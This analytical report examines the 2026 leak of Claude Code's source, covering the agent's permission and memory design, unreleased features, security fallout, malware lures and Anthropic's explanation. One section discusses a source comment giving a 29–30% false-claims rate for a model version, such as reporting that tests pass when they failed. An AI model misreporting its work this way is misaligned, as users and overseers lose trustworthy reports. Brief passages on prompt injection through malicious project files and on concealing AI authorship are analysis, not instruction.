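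*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the permission system as "deny-first", meaning that a rule forbidding an action overrides one allowing it. If a user lets Claude Code read every file in a project but forbids it to read the one that holds passwords, the prohibition applies to that file. If no rule covers an action, Claude Code asks the user.

Claude Code has seven permission modes, which differ in how much the agent may do without asking. In auto mode, a machine-learning classifier judges the agent's requests. Anthropic had found that users approved 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that many had stopped reading them.

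All these checks run outside the model. Liu and colleagues argue that someone who manipulates the model therefore can't make it override them. This is an advantage of the design, though it depends on the checks having no flaws.

Liu and colleagues also repeat a community estimate that only 1.6% of the code is "AI decision logic" and the rest is supporting infrastructure. That figure is less precise than it looks, because dividing the code into those two categories takes judgment, but most of the program clearly does fairly conventional work.

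### Memory

Claude Code's memory has three layers. The first is a short index called MEMORY.md, which is always in the model's context. Each line is about 150 characters long and gives the location of a note. The second layer is the notes, which are stored in separate topic files that Claude Code opens only when a task needs them. The third is transcripts of past sessions, which Claude Code searches for particular terms but never reads in full.

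If a user returns to a project after a week and asks about the payment tests, the index might point to a file called payments.md, and Claude would read only that file. According to VentureBeat, the instructions tell the model to treat its memory as a "hint" and check it against the actual code. This is sensible because the code may have changed in the meantime.

Claude Code also shortens long conversations, and accounts differ on the number of steps. *Inside Claude Code* describes three, the security company Straiker refers to four, and Liu and colleagues list five. Liu and colleagues' count is probably the most reliable because they traced the steps to specific source files. The lower counts may group some steps together.

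### KAIROS

Of the unreleased features, KAIROS attracted the most attention. VentureBeat reports that the name appears more than 150 times in the source. With KAIROS on, Claude Code would keep running in the background, where it could fix errors without being asked and send the user push notifications. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* (2026) mentions a "blocking budget" of 15 seconds per cycle, apparently to keep the agent from holding up the user's work.

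A related process, autoDream, would tidy the memory while the user was idle by merging duplicate notes, removing contradictions and turning vague observations into definite facts. The last step seems risky, since a note that the tests "may be failing because of the time zone" could lose the word "may". The instruction to check memory against the code would limit the damage.

SOCRadar cautioned that dormant code is not an official roadmap. Companies abandon unfinished features, and a flag doesn't come with a launch date.

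Some related features reached customers. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes automatic memory, scheduled tasks and background commands as documented features. Users can therefore schedule work or leave a command running, which is part of what readers expected from KAIROS. These features still fall short of an agent that finds its own work, and Anthropic may have built them separately from KAIROS.

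The handbook also covers auto mode, but Anthropic had already explained that feature itself by mid-April. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of the risks auto mode addresses, including honest mistakes by the model and hidden instructions in the material it reads.

### Undercover mode, decoys and codenames

Undercover mode is a set of instructions for Claude to follow when Anthropic's employees use it on public open-source projects. The prompt quoted by The Hacker News forbids internal information in commit messages and includes the line "Do not blow your cover." Trend Micro describes the mode as a way to stop the model from accidentally revealing codenames. VentureBeat emphasises that it also keeps mentions of AI out of the public record.

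One commenter on the discussion forum Hacker News called the feature a "nothingburger", pointing out that the prompt was plainly for internal use and that any customer can already turn off the line that credits Claude as co-author.

Keeping codenames out of public code is ordinary confidentiality, but leaving out the AI's involvement is more questionable because some open-source projects restrict AI-written contributions and their maintainers may want to know. The same problem arises with the customer setting, so it isn't unique to Anthropic.

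The decoy tools were a defence against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A competitor could record the traffic between Claude Code and Claude and use it as training data. With the defence on, that traffic includes descriptions of tools that don't exist, so a model trained on it could learn to call them. Decoys are useful only while a competitor can't tell them from real tools, so the leak probably did more harm to this defence than to the permission checks, which have to work even against someone who knows the rules.

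The files also contained several codenames. Fennec was Claude Opus 4.6, and Numbat was an unreleased model. VentureBeat and Trend Micro disagree about two others. Capybara was a variant of Claude 4.6 according to VentureBeat and a "new model" according to Trend Micro. VentureBeat treats Tengu as another model, but Trend Micro identifies it as the codename of the Claude Code project.

Some of Anthropic's model plans were already public. Nolan reported that days earlier, the company had exposed close to 3,000 internal files, including a draft announcement of its upcoming model, Mythos.

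### The 30% comment

A comment in the source gives a false-claims rate of 29–30% for version 8 of Capybara, compared with 16.7% for version 4. *Inside Claude Code* generalized this to say that the model makes false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, and suggested that Anthropic had tuned it to jump to conclusions.

The comment can't support that much. As a note from one programmer to others, it is good evidence that someone at Anthropic had these figures and thought they mattered for the code beside them. But it isn't clear from reports of the comment what counted as a false claim, how many cases Anthropic tested or how it chose them. Comments also don't affect how a program runs, so they can easily go out of date without anyone noticing.

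The rate of false claims could depend heavily on which cases were tested. A coding agent makes an obvious false claim when it reports that tests passed but they failed. Suppose Anthropic tested Capybara on 100 tasks that earlier models had misreported, and Capybara misreported 30. It might misreport only two of 100 ordinary tasks.

Comparing the versions is more informative than looking at either figure alone, provided that both were given the same test. That seems likely, since the programmer put the two numbers side by side. If so, version 8 was worse than version 4 in this respect when the programmer wrote the comment, but the comparison doesn't show why, or whether customers ever used version 8 in that state.

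Anthropic seems to have considered false claims a problem. Barbaste and colleagues found an instruction that forbids Claude to claim "all tests pass" when the output shows failures. It was in a part of the prompt that went to Anthropic's internal builds first, so customers didn't have it yet. The instruction may well be a response to the same measurements.

### How much did competitors gain?

Another commenter on Hacker News thought the flag names revealed more than the code did, and wrote that "you can't un-leak a roadmap." VentureBeat expected competitors to use the design as well, and build similar agents with a fraction of the research budget.

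Competitors already had plenty of designs to study, because OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral all developed their coding agents in public. By July 2026, the source of OpenAI's Codex had about 1.1 million lines, roughly twice the figure usually given for Claude Code.

People had also studied Claude Code itself before the leak. Mario Zechner modified its bundle in 2025, and *Just Ask*, a January 2026 paper, obtained its system prompts.

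However, these earlier studies probably missed most of the unreleased features, because a bundler can delete switched-off code that remains in the source map. There is therefore a much stronger case for serious commercial harm from revealing Anthropic's plans than from revealing the working parts of the program.

Some evidence suggests that other agents imitated Claude Code after the leak. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of several agents in April and again in July. In that time, OpenAI added hooks (points where users can attach their own commands) to Codex and gave them almost exactly the same names as Claude Code's. It also added a tool that imports a user's Claude Code sessions. Of the agents compared, only Claude Code searched for tools on demand in April, but two more did by July.

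None of this required copying from the leak, though the timing would fit. Customers have to know the names of the hooks to use them, so OpenAI could have learned the names from the product. Barbaste and colleagues describe the other agents' tool searches as independent implementations.

A copied harness might not have improved a rival's results much either. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, has a reported score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Claude Code's own reported score in spring 2026 was 72.7%. The two used different models and settings, so the scores don't show that the small agent is better, but they suggest that a capable model needs little help from its harness on such tasks. Most of the code in a large harness handles safety, error recovery, cost control and convenience, which customers value but such a test doesn't measure.

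Google evidently still thinks a private harness is worth having. In May 2026 it announced a closed-source successor to its open-source coding agent, Gemini CLI.

On this evidence, the leak harmed Anthropic commercially, but probably only modestly. Anthropic mainly lost the advantage of surprise, which would have shrunk anyway as the company launched or dropped the features.

### What did researchers use the code for?

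Anthropic publishes instructions for using Claude Code but no detailed account of its architecture, so the leak gave researchers a rare chance to study the internals of a leading commercial agent. Liu and colleagues published their analysis of version 2.1.88 two weeks later. They state that they used only "publicly available online sources" and no unauthorised material, and that the rights to the code belong to Anthropic. The copies they found were publicly available, but Anthropic hadn't authorised anyone to put them online.

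Barbaste and colleagues used the code to compare Claude Code with ten other agents. None of the eleven used a general-purpose agent framework (a ready-made library for building agents). They all searched code with simpler methods, such as text search, instead of using vector embeddings to search by meaning.

None of the eleven prompts told the model to refuse harmful requests. The companies leave that to the model's training, so someone who reads a harness learns little about how the model decides what to refuse.

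Barbaste and colleagues call Claude Code the weakest part of their study for reproducibility because its files came from a copy in circulation, while the other agents have official public histories. By July the files were also out of date, since Anthropic had kept releasing new versions without their source.

Other papers discussed the incident more than the code. *SDAD* cited KAIROS as a sign that Anthropic had designed the product around agents, but gave no estimate of how much of the code an AI had written.

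*VibeGuard* (2026) recreated the packaging mistake to test a program that checks software before release. The program produced ten findings, two of them critical, and would have blocked publication under any of its three policies. But the recreated project had no .npmignore file, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude Code also lacked one. The test was also easy because the paper's test projects had deliberately clear-cut faults.

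### Did the leak make Claude Code easier to attack?

Claude Code can run commands and edit files, so a flaw in it could give an attacker access to a developer's computer. A common danger is a stranger's project that contains malicious settings or text meant to mislead the agent. With readable source, an attacker can study how Claude Code handles such material instead of guessing. Straiker, Trend Micro and Zscaler warned about this.

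Zscaler added that the leak made known flaws "far easier to weaponize", and gave two examples. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the security company Check Point disclosed both in February, before the leak. The more serious flaw, rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity, could let a malicious project run commands before the user agreed to trust it. The other, rated 5.3, could send the user's login credentials to an attacker.

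Anthropic had fixed these flaws in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65, both older than 2.1.88. Zscaler's warning therefore matters only to people with copies that predate the fixes. The two cases also show that researchers could find serious flaws without the leaked source.

Trend Micro reports that someone disclosed a critical vulnerability within days of the leak, and takes this as proof that people were analysing the code. The timing suggests a link, but Trend Micro doesn't explain how the finder discovered the vulnerability. Neither security company describes a victim of an attack that used a flaw found in the leaked files.

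Readable code also helps people find flaws and report them to Anthropic, which can then fix them for every customer who updates. VentureBeat advised users to inspect the settings in an unfamiliar project before running Claude Code there, which was good advice even before the leak.

### Five empty packages

Anyone who tried to build the recovered source needed several packages that Anthropic had kept private. If a stranger registers the name of a private package on npm, a developer's computer may download the stranger's version by mistake. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

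Soon after the leak, an npm user called pacifier136 registered five empty packages whose names matched Claude Code's internal packages, including audio-capture-napi and url-handler-napi. Clément Dumas, a security researcher, warned that the owner could wait for people to install them and then add malicious code in an update. SOCRadar attributed the registrations to attackers.

The Hacker News first reported the same thing, but later added that Anthropic appeared to have reserved the names to keep attackers from using them. The original warning is still higher up in the article, so readers could easily miss the correction. Either way, an empty package does no harm, and there is no report that these five ever contained anything else.

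### Malware offered as the leaked code

Customers who received version 2.1.88 were in no direct danger from the source map, a text file that the program doesn't need in order to run. People who went looking for the leaked code took a greater risk.

Trend Micro found 104 GitHub repositories that used keywords related to the leak and were created within a week of it, and confirmed two as malicious. Zscaler examined the same two and found a working download in only one. The other's "Download ZIP" button did nothing at the time.

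The working repository was advertised as the leaked source with "unlocked" enterprise features and no message limits. It appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code". The download contained a Windows program that installed Vidar, which steals browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* (2026) reports a third program, PureLog Stealer, which also steals passwords and wallets.

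According to Trend Micro, the first archive went up at 2:05 pm Pacific time on 31 March, roughly 13 hours after Chaofan Shou's post. That time may not be exact, since another entry in the same list has an end time earlier than its start time. The criminals could move this fast because they had been running the scheme since February under the names of more than 25 other products and only had to add another name. After GitHub blocked their account, they returned with an almost identical one.

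By 7 April, the repository had 838 stars and 1,060 forks, and its latest archive had 533 downloads. Total downloads were higher, because the criminals had replaced two earlier archives, which erased their download counts. The number of infected computers is unknown. Some downloads probably came from security researchers, and a download could infect a computer only if someone unpacked the archive and ran the program on Windows.

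### The axios attack

On the night of the leak, attackers also published malicious versions of axios, a popular library for sending web requests. Versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 installed a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Both were on npm from 00:21 to 03:29 UTC on 31 March.

Claude Code uses axios, so some people suspected a connection between the leak and the malicious versions of that library. SOCRadar found no confirmation of one, and its timeline makes one unlikely. The malicious versions relied on a second package, plain-crypto-js. A clean version of that package appeared at 05:57 UTC on 30 March, more than 16 hours before Anthropic uploaded Claude Code 2.1.88, so the attackers had probably begun preparing before the leak. The causes also differed, since the attackers tampered with axios, while Anthropic published its own file by mistake.

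VentureBeat and The Hacker News warned that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code from npm during those three hours might have received the malicious axios. The precaution was reasonable, but the risk was probably smaller than it sounded. Anthropic built version 2.1.88 before the malicious versions existed, so any copy of axios bundled into it was clean. A customer could have received a malicious copy only if npm downloaded axios separately during installation, and neither outlet showed that it did.

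Zscaler called the coincidence "a perfect storm" for people who updated Claude Code that day. But the timing was fortunate for people who rushed to build the leaked code, because the malicious versions had been removed from npm almost five hours before Shou's post.

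## What does "human error" explain, and what does it leave out?

Anthropic's explanation that someone made a mistake during a release is probably true, and there is no sign of an intruder. But it doesn't explain why one mistake was enough to publish the source code of a major product, about a year after a similar exposure.

### The statement, claim by claim

On 31 March, Anthropic gave several news outlets the same short statement, which Axios quotes. Outsiders could check some of the statement's claims against the package.

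| Claim | Could outsiders check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The release "included some internal source code" | yes | true, though "some" was nearly all of Claude Code |
| "No sensitive customer data or credentials were involved or exposed" | mostly, by searching the files | no report of either |
| It was "a release packaging issue" | yes | the package contained the map |
| The cause was "human error" | no | only Anthropic has the release records |
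| It was "not a security breach" | partly | no sign of an intruder, but definitions of a breach differ |
| Anthropic was "rolling out measures" | only if they changed the package | later packages have no map |

The word "some" is accurate for Anthropic's code as a whole, but it understates how much of Claude Code was exposed, because the map held nearly all of the program that customers run.

The claim that no credentials were exposed is easier to believe now than it was on the day of the leak. Many access keys follow recognisable patterns, so a person can scan thousands of text files for them in minutes. Thousands of people had the files, and if any of them had found a working key, it would probably have made the news, although someone could have found one and kept quiet.

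Attackers can also use information that is neither customer data nor a credential. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, told Nolan he was worried that the code could reveal non-public details of Anthropic's internal systems, such as its APIs (the interfaces through which programs communicate). A sophisticated attacker might use these details to look for ways around the company's safeguards.

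### A manual step

Boris Cherny gave a fuller account that night in an X post quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*. Cherny wrote that Anthropic's process for releasing Claude Code had a few manual steps and that "we didn't do one of the steps correctly", but didn't identify the step.

ITPro quotes Cherny as saying that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault - it's the process, the culture, or the infra". Cherny also said nobody had been fired and that the remedy was more automation, with Claude checking the results. The team had already made a few improvements and planned a couple more.

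Software teams call this approach a blameless review, and they adopted it from fields such as aviation and medicine. One reason for it is that people who expect punishment hide what they did, so the company learns less about what went wrong. The other is that if a process makes a mistake easy, whoever replaces the person who made it can easily make it too.

In a well-known example from the Second World War, American bomber pilots kept landing safely and then retracting the wheels by mistake. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the levers for the wheels and the wing flaps were close together and felt alike. Calling these accidents pilot error was accurate, but the remedy was to give the levers different shapes.

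By this reasoning, an investigation should start with "human error". Anthropic's press statement did not go beyond it, but Cherny also named a missing safeguard, saying a manual step "should have been better automated".

"Never" is too strong, though, because a manager who knew about the risk and turned down an easy check would deserve some blame. A blameless review also doesn't excuse the company. NodeSource places responsibility with whoever owns the release process, which is compatible with not blaming the employee who missed the step.

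### Did the safeguards fail, or were there none?

Paz thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed them. Anthropic's account defends the employee but is awkward for the company, because it would mean the normal process let through a 59.8 MB source map. That process either had no check for source maps or had one that didn't work.

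Paz similarly compared the release process at a large company to a vault that needs several keys. Paz said that at Anthropic "it seems that the process wasn't in place", so one wrong setting or click could expose everything. Paz was judging from outside and couldn't know what checks Anthropic had. But Cherny's account supports the claim that one error could be enough, because a mistake in a single manual step led to the map being published.

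Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, gave another explanation on 1 April, blaming "process errors" and "the incredibly rapid release cycle that we've had around Claude Code". Frequent releases give people more chances to get a manual step wrong. However, a script can search a package for .map files in seconds, so speed is a poor reason for not having an automated check. A team that releases almost every day has more to gain from automating the check than one that releases twice a year.

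Cherny's remedy is sensible, but for a known danger such as a .map file, a simple script is a better checker than a language model like Claude because it gives the same result every time. A model could be useful for problems nobody wrote a rule for, such as an unfamiliar file or a bundle that has suddenly grown several times larger.

The plan fits the way the team already works. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Cherny's view that automating one stage of a process moves the bottleneck to the next. After Claude Code sped up coding at Anthropic, code review became the bottleneck, and the company assigned it to a team of Claude instances. The leak suggests that packaging had not kept up either, though the result there was a mistake rather than a delay.

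### "Not a security breach"

Most people would take a security breach to mean a break-in. By that standard, Anthropic was right that there was no breach, and Smith was equally firm that these were "absolutely not breaches or hacks". Professional definitions of a breach are often broader.

| Definition | Does it require an intruder? | Does it cover the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sense: someone breaks into a system | yes | no |
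| Incident, according to the US standards agency NIST: an event that actually or potentially jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system | no | yes |
| Breach, in Verizon's annual report on data breaches: an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party | no | probably |
| Personal data breach, under the EU's data protection law (GDPR): a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data | no | not on the evidence so far, because the law covers only personal data |

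The entry for Verizon's definition is "probably" because Anthropic allowed its customers to download the package containing the file but had not authorised them to read the source code. Verizon's report also has a category for employees' errors, including publishing something to the wrong audience.

It was still useful for Anthropic to rule out a break-in. An intruder who could take the source code might also be able to alter the next release, so customers would have to worry about what they were installing. A packaging mistake doesn't raise that concern.

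CodePawl defends Anthropic on different grounds, arguing that the leak isn't a security vulnerability because anyone could already extract the code from the minified bundle. This is reasonable if the question is whether the map made customers' computers unsafe, but it doesn't address the complaint about confidentiality.

AkitaOnRails calls Anthropic's wording "technically true" but objects to it. The wording can make the leak sound like something outside the security team's job. By contrast, IANS's *Anthropic's Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026) reports that the firm's security advisers want companies to treat control over releases as a frontline security priority. That seems right to me, because Anthropic wanted to keep the code confidential and failed, which is a security incident by NIST's definition even though nobody attacked the company.

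### The exposure in early 2025

Anthropic had already exposed Claude Code's source in early 2025, when the program was a research preview. According to Nolan, the code showed how the tool worked and how it connected to Anthropic's internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*, citing the blockchain news site Odaily, dates the exposure to February 2025 and attributes it to a source map in the npm package. Anthropic removed the old version and deleted the map.

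The best contemporary evidence is a pair of copyright notices that Anthropic sent to GitHub on 10 March 2025. The first (GitHub, 2025) listed the repository dnakov/claude-code and nearly 190 of its forks. Anthropic stated that most or all of the forks infringed to the same extent, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 438 repositories. This gave Anthropic some warning, a year before its 2026 notice, that GitHub might apply a notice to many more forks than the notice listed.

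The second notice, also published by GitHub (2025), covered 15 repositories. The main one was a coding assistant called OpenAGI. Its owner had removed Claude Code's login requirement, so anyone with an Anthropic API key could use it. The notice quotes the project's description of its TypeScript code as "extracted from the official Claude Code package".

Together, the notices show that Anthropic recognised these copies as its own code and hadn't permitted them, but not how the code got out, because neither mentions a source map. The second notice says that Anthropic's public GitHub repository, "when first created, contained additional files", which could mean that some of the code came from there.

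The source map is still the more likely origin. OpenAGI's description refers to the package. Someone who had extracted the code also wrote, in a Hacker News thread about the dnakov copy, that it "was published with full source maps but later removed". GitHub also asks on its form where the original work is posted, which may be why the notices refer to Anthropic's repository at all.

### Was 2026 the second time or the third?

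Axios counted the 2026 leak as the second in just over a year. InfoQ wrote that it was "reportedly the third instance of this class of error", and CodePawl listed three, in February 2025, around September 2025 and in March 2026. CodePawl gives no version number, link or other evidence for the September leak.

Noqta, a technology blog, reports that versions 0.2.8 and 0.2.28 both contained full source maps in 2025, which may explain the different counts. Together with 2.1.88, that would make three faulty versions, or two episodes, since the two early versions could be treated as one. Neither early version can be the supposed September leak, because Anthropic's version numbers began with 1 by then.

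"Second" is the better-supported answer. A September exposure is possible, but a third leak of such a closely watched program would probably have left more evidence. There were no copyright notices like those of March 2025, and the people who mention the September exposure don't describe what they found.

The earlier exposure makes "human error" a less satisfying explanation. In March 2025 Anthropic knew that the npm package could expose its source code, and it took this seriously enough to send legal notices. If there was no September leak, Anthropic then kept source maps out of the package for about a year, through well over a hundred version numbers, so something must have been keeping them out. It may have been the manual step that Cherny mentioned, in which case Anthropic's fix for the 2025 problem depended on someone getting that step right every time.

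### The Mythos files

Five days before the source code leak, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that close to 3,000 unpublished files connected to Anthropic's blog were open to the public. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, reviewed them for the article. Many were discarded images and logos. Others described a forthcoming model and a private retreat for chief executives of large European companies. Fortune (2026) identified the model as Mythos from a draft blog post among the files.

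Anthropic stored the material for its website in a content management system (CMS), a program for preparing and publishing web pages. The system made each upload public unless an employee marked it private, which Anthropic's staff had apparently forgotten to do. Anyone who knew how to query the system could obtain files without logging in, including files that didn't appear on any page. Anthropic closed off access after Fortune told it about the problem, and blamed "human error in the CMS configuration".

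The statement on Claude Code used almost the same wording, and the underlying weakness was almost the same too. npm also publishes everything in the release folder unless a developer limits which files to include. With defaults like these, forgetting a step can make a confidential file public. If the blog's system had kept uploads private by default, an employee who forgot a setting would have published a page with a missing picture, and someone would soon have noticed.

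Anthropic's two mistakes came to light in the same week but need not have happened then. Many of the files in the exposed store of blog drafts were left over from old posts, so the store had probably been open for some time before anyone reported it. Reporters described the source code leak as Anthropic's second slip in a week, which is somewhat misleading because it makes the company sound as though it had suddenly become careless. The mistakes also involved different systems, and Smith's explanation about Claude Code's release cycle can't account for the open store of drafts.

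Other companies have made similar mistakes. Nolan notes that in late 2025 Apple launched a redesigned App Store website with its debugging files still active, so anyone with a browser could read the site's code. Apple had far more experience releasing software than Anthropic, so its mistake makes Anthropic's look less unusual, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's happened again.

### Did AI make the mistake?

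Because Claude writes so much of Claude Code, some people suspected that it had caused the leak. There is circumstantial evidence for this. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says that Claude assists with all of the team's pull requests, so it may well have helped write the build settings or release scripts.

That does not show that Claude made the mistake. Cherny described a step that people did by hand, and Engineer's Codex reports that he confirmed the cause was a plain developer error. A person can also forget a release step whether a human or a model wrote the program.

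After the Mythos exposure, Anthropic said the problem was "unrelated to Claude, Cowork, or any Anthropic AI tools". (Cowork is its agent for office work.) Its statement on the source code has no such sentence. This might mean that Claude had some part in the release, or only that the spokesperson was answering a different question. The release logs would show whether Claude was involved, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

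AI may have contributed indirectly. If Claude lets a small team produce changes faster, the team will release more often and so repeat any step that still depends on a person's attention more often. This fits what Smith and Cherny said, but the argument concerns how the team organised its work, and it would apply equally if the team had doubled its output by hiring more programmers.

### Was it a stunt?

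Another theory is that Anthropic leaked the code on purpose to get attention. Hegde's *The Great Claude Code Leak of 2026* sets out the case for this theory but concludes that human error is more likely.

Hegde's most interesting evidence is the timing. The leak came just before 1–7 April, the planned launch period given in the files for Buddy, the virtual pet, which looked like an April Fools' joke. Anthropic had also angered developers ten days earlier with legal threats against OpenCode, a rival coding tool, and Hegde says the leak reversed their mood within 48 hours. Hegde adds that a second leak in one week looks suspicious.

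The launch dates are weak evidence, because a program under rapid development nearly always has something about to launch. Anthropic could also have shown off Buddy without giving competitors the rest of the program. Hegde doesn't measure the change in developers' mood, and even a real improvement wouldn't show that Anthropic had planned it. The blog files in the second leak had probably been public before that week.

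Hegde also asks why Anthropic hadn't fixed the known bug in Bun, but that bug affected a part of Bun that Claude Code doesn't use.

Anthropic's response suggests that the leak wasn't a stunt. The company withdrew the package and sent GitHub a takedown notice, which angered developers again. It didn't pursue every remaining copy. A simpler explanation is that it couldn't have removed them all, though Hegde takes this as a sign that Anthropic didn't mind the leak.

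Cherny also played down the features that were supposedly being advertised. NDTV quotes a post in which Cherny wrote that 90% of the team's ideas don't ship because they aren't good enough. Someone running a publicity campaign would be unlikely to say that.

One of Hegde's arguments against the theory, that nobody would time a stunt to coincide with the attack on axios, doesn't work. Anthropic uploaded version 2.1.88 nearly two hours before the malicious versions of axios appeared, so it could not have taken them into account.

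The theory that the leak was a stunt is hard to disprove completely, since a well-planned stunt would look like an accident. But explaining the leak as an accident doesn't require a motive, and Anthropic had apparently made the same mistake in 2025, when few people had heard of Claude Code.

### What happened afterwards?

The only known official inquiry into the leak is a letter from Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives. On 2 April, he asked Dario Amodei to explain the leaks and recent changes to Anthropic's internal safety policies. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) quotes his warning that if Claude is replicated, "we sacrifice the competitive edge" that the United States has built in national security.

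This overstates what the leak made possible, because nobody can replicate Claude from Claude Code's source code. Gottheimer's concern about distillation by Chinese companies is better founded, since the files revealed the decoy tools that Anthropic used against it. A letter from one member of Congress also carries much less force than a formal investigation, because the recipient has no legal duty to answer. Axios printed Anthropic's 31 March statement as the company's response, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have publicly answered Gottheimer's questions since.

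InfoQ noted in April that Anthropic had not detailed any remedy beyond withdrawing the package. That still appears true in early December 2026, apart from Cherny's posts and Smith's interview. Many software companies publish a post-mortem after a serious failure, with a timeline, the causes and a list of changes. Anthropic could have named the manual step and described the new checks without revealing anything the leak hadn't already made public.

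The most visible change is that Anthropic later reduced the package to a small launcher. This removed the files involved in the leak, but Anthropic may have done it for other reasons, such as making Claude Code easier to install. No one has reported another source map in a Claude Code release since March.

Claude Code had a different privacy problem in November. Lazzaroni (2026) reports in *Anthropic reconnaît avoir fait fuiter les adresses e-mail de ses utilisateurs* that the program had sent users' personal email addresses to websites without their permission. On 5 November, one user complained of receiving dozens of fraudulent emails a day and blamed Claude Code for including the address in requests it made while searching the web. Such complaints began in April. Anthropic apologised and added a protection, but tests published on 9 November raised doubts about how well it worked.

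This incident differed from the source map leak because the addresses went out while the program was running, not in a package. It was arguably worse for the affected users because it exposed their information, while the March leak exposed Anthropic's.
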